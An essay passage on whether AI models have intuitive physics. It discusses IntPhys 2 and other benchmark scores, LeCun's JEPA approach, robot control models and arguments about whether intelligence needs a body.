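Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should change course and can't carry straight on. If there is no brick, the reverse is true. Each route therefore appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a model can't do well just by learning which route looks odd. The viewer also has to remember what was there, because something always blocks the view for a while or the camera turns away.

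Chatbots simply answer whether the video is plausible. For models that predict video, the researchers measure surprise instead:

surprise = average distance between what the model predicted and what happened

The model gets a pair of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, right if the impossible one departs further from its predictions. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that this test assumes a model whose predictions capture real physics will predict possible videos more accurately than impossible ones.

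The table compares scores on the original IntPhys, which had much simpler scenes, with scores on the part of IntPhys 2 whose answers Meta keeps private. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

| System | What it does | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicts an abstract description of the video | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | The same | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | Generates video | 85.4% | 48.8% |
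| VideoMAEv2 | Fills in missing pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers questions about video | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | | – | 92.4% |

The top two model scores on IntPhys 2 are barely distinguishable from guessing. V-JEPA 2's score works out to 97 of 172 pairs, or about 56%, and random guessing on that many pairs would score between about 42% and 58% 19 times out of 20. Gemini judged 344 single videos, which is harder than comparing pairs, and its score is just outside the corresponding range for guessing (45% to 55%).

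It is less clear what the models lack. The video predictors typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, while IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than earlier tests did. Bordes and colleagues name this demand on short-term memory as a notable possible cause of the failures. A model might have learned that bricks are solid and still fail because it has lost track of a hidden brick. They nevertheless conclude that the field needs new architectures as well as new training methods. Their results don't establish the need for new architectures, because they can't distinguish a memory failure from a poor understanding of physics.

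### The latest scores

Meta's *Leaderboard* is the only way to get a score on the private videos, and none of the leading models of 2026 appears to have a published score there. The newer results are for the public videos and mostly come from small models. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open vision-language models, which scored 48% to 50% when asked directly. Giving them a library of physical rules and worked examples raised the best score to about 54%. One of the four called nearly every video plausible. Wang and colleagues think training encourages this, since most videos on the internet show things that can happen.

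The best recent evidence on leading models is from a different test. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, used real and AI-generated videos with multiple-choice questions. The results below compare two pairs of successive models:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled frames in order | 52.0% | 90.7% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
| Identify the physical cause of an event | 68.8% | 77.1% | 56.8% | 77.6% |
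| Say what happens next | 48.1% | 58.5% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Say what would happen if a condition changed | 37.0% | 49.6% | 33.6% | 44.5% |

Most of these abilities improved quickly, but GPT-6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.2 at predicting what happens next. Some of the wrong answers differ only slightly from the right one, for example on whether an object stops just before a mark or exactly at it. The tables include no human scores, so we can't tell how far 58.5% is from human performance.

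Models also do poorly when an outcome depends on hidden physical properties, such as friction. The Physion++ test pairs scenes that start with the objects in the same places but end differently because of such a property. A model gets credit only if it predicts both endings. *PhysMind* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of the pairs right, while random guessing gets 22.9%.

### Predicting without pixels

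Yann LeCun thinks the problem starts with what models learn to predict. In a video of a car driving past a tree, a model can predict where the car will be in a second, but not how each leaf will flutter. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. LeCun instead proposes the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the scene and can omit unpredictable details such as the fluttering.

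1. An encoder network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network uses those numbers to guess the numbers for a hidden part.
3. A second encoder processes the hidden part itself.
4. Training reduces the difference between the guess and the second encoder's output:

error = | P(E(visible)) − E′(hidden) |

Here E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing. V-JEPA avoids this by not training E′ directly and instead setting its weights to a slowly updated average of E's.

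The best result for abstract prediction is V-JEPA's 98.3% on the original IntPhys, compared with 59.4% for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels. But Cosmos-4B, a video generator, scored 85.4%, so predicting abstractly isn't the only way to do well. On IntPhys 2, the approaches perform similarly. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers to read the answer from the internal numbers of several video models. Accuracy ranged from roughly 55% to 68%, and video generators did about as well as encoders like V-JEPA 2. The generators therefore contain at least some information about what is physically possible, even if it doesn't show in the videos they make.

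*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators by asking them to continue a real video. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of this test. In one scene, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck. Wan2.2-5B, a video generator with five billion weights, produced a realistic-looking collision, but the duck did not move.

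PhiZero separates the two jobs. It first predicts 256 symbols that describe the changes in a four-second clip, and then a version of the same Wan generator draws the result. It scored 41.2, against 21.2 for Wan2.2-5B alone and 32.2 for a Wan model with 14 billion weights. This supports LeCun's idea that it helps to predict changes before appearances. But PhiZero also had extra training, and without its simulated videos it scored 37.7. On the public part of IntPhys 2 it got 56.3%, the best result in Shang and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't include V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5%.

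PhiZero also shows that the two camps are more alike than they sound. Its symbol predictor is an ordinary vision-language model with 25,000 symbols added to its vocabulary, and V-JEPA's encoders and predictor are transformers. Of the five kinds of change, V-JEPA mainly introduces a new training objective, although LeCun's full plan also includes parts for planning and judging outcomes.

The opposing view is that bigger models trained on more images and video will gain these abilities anyway. *LikePhys* (Yuan et al., 2026) found that video generators understand physics better as they grow, but the gains can be small. In results on that test listed by Shang and colleagues, the Wan model with 1.3 billion weights had an error rate of 48.0%, and the one with 14 billion had 43.8%. Guessing would give 50%. If every tenfold increase in size cut the error rate by four points, reaching 10% would take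 about eight more tenfold increases. That is a crude extrapolation from two models, but it makes size alone look unpromising.

Khoja and Hiscott have better evidence in the related skill of spatial reasoning, where scores on part of the SPACE test rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5 in 15 months. The PhysVista results also support their view overall. But they expected ordinary engineering to bring significant gains on IntPhys 2 itself, and nobody has yet shown any. Scores for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on the private videos would be more useful than further argument.

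### Robots built on language models

The robot model OpenVLA divides each component of a robot arm's movement, such as moving left or turning the wrist, into 256 steps. It then outputs a token for each component, just as a language model outputs words.

How well such robots do depends heavily on the conditions. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and supplied about 200 demonstrations of each. The winning entry, which used a successor to pi-0, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The same family of models did far better with practice on a single job. Physical Intelligence, which makes them, reported in November 2025 that one had made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

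A JEPA can control a robot too. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Given photographs of the goal, the system predicts the results of various movements and chooses the one that should bring it closest. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

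All these results are from 2025, so robots may well do better now. The 26% result matters more than the espresso result for a requirement about acquiring skills in any domain. Making coffee for thirteen hours shows that a robot can become reliable at one job after practising it, but a home help has to deal with whatever is in the kitchen. It isn't clear that closing this gap requires a new architecture, because robots have had far less data to learn from. OpenVLA's robot training used about 970,000 demonstrations, which is tiny compared with the text available to a language model.

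### Whether a body is necessary

The usual argument against requiring a body is that people with severe paralysis are still generally intelligent. Defenders of embodiment answer that these people formed their concepts with the help of a body. Bakshi cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience through metaphor, as when we speak of "grasping" an idea or of prices "rising".

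People who lacked an ability from birth are a better test of whether intelligence requires bodily experience than someone paralysed at 30, who has already had decades of it. Many of the children born without arms or legs around 1960 because their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide grew up with ordinary intelligence. People blind from birth learn a good deal about colours from conversation. So no particular limb or sense seems to be necessary. But all these people could still touch, hear or taste, and nobody has grown up without a body, so human cases can't rule out that some minimum of bodily experience is needed.

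However, the minimum may be very low. If one sense and one way of acting are enough, a model with a camera and control of a computer mouse might qualify. And if the claim is only about how concepts first form, it concerns a system's history, which is not part of the working definition.

A defender of embodiment can still argue that no other route works in practice, and that language models use "grasp an idea" correctly only because they learned from people with hands. That may be true, but a system could still use concepts it borrowed from people. V-JEPA 2 is some evidence that watching can replace much of the acting, at least for simple tasks. A more direct test would be to train two identical networks on the same videos, let only one also control a robot, and see which better predicts unfamiliar scenes.

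A list restricted to cognitive work should leave out body control. It should also leave out grounding in Harnad's sense, since nobody can test it, though any entry on perception can reasonably include matching words to things. The list should keep physical prediction, because some cognitive work requires it even when no body control is involved. For example, an insurance clerk who reads that a parked car rolled uphill into a wall needs to notice that something is wrong.

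Since the entry shouldn't depend on sight, examiners could give a model each scene twice, once as a video and once as a written list of positions, speeds and materials. A model that fails only on the video has trouble seeing or remembering the scene, while one that fails on both versions can't do the physics.
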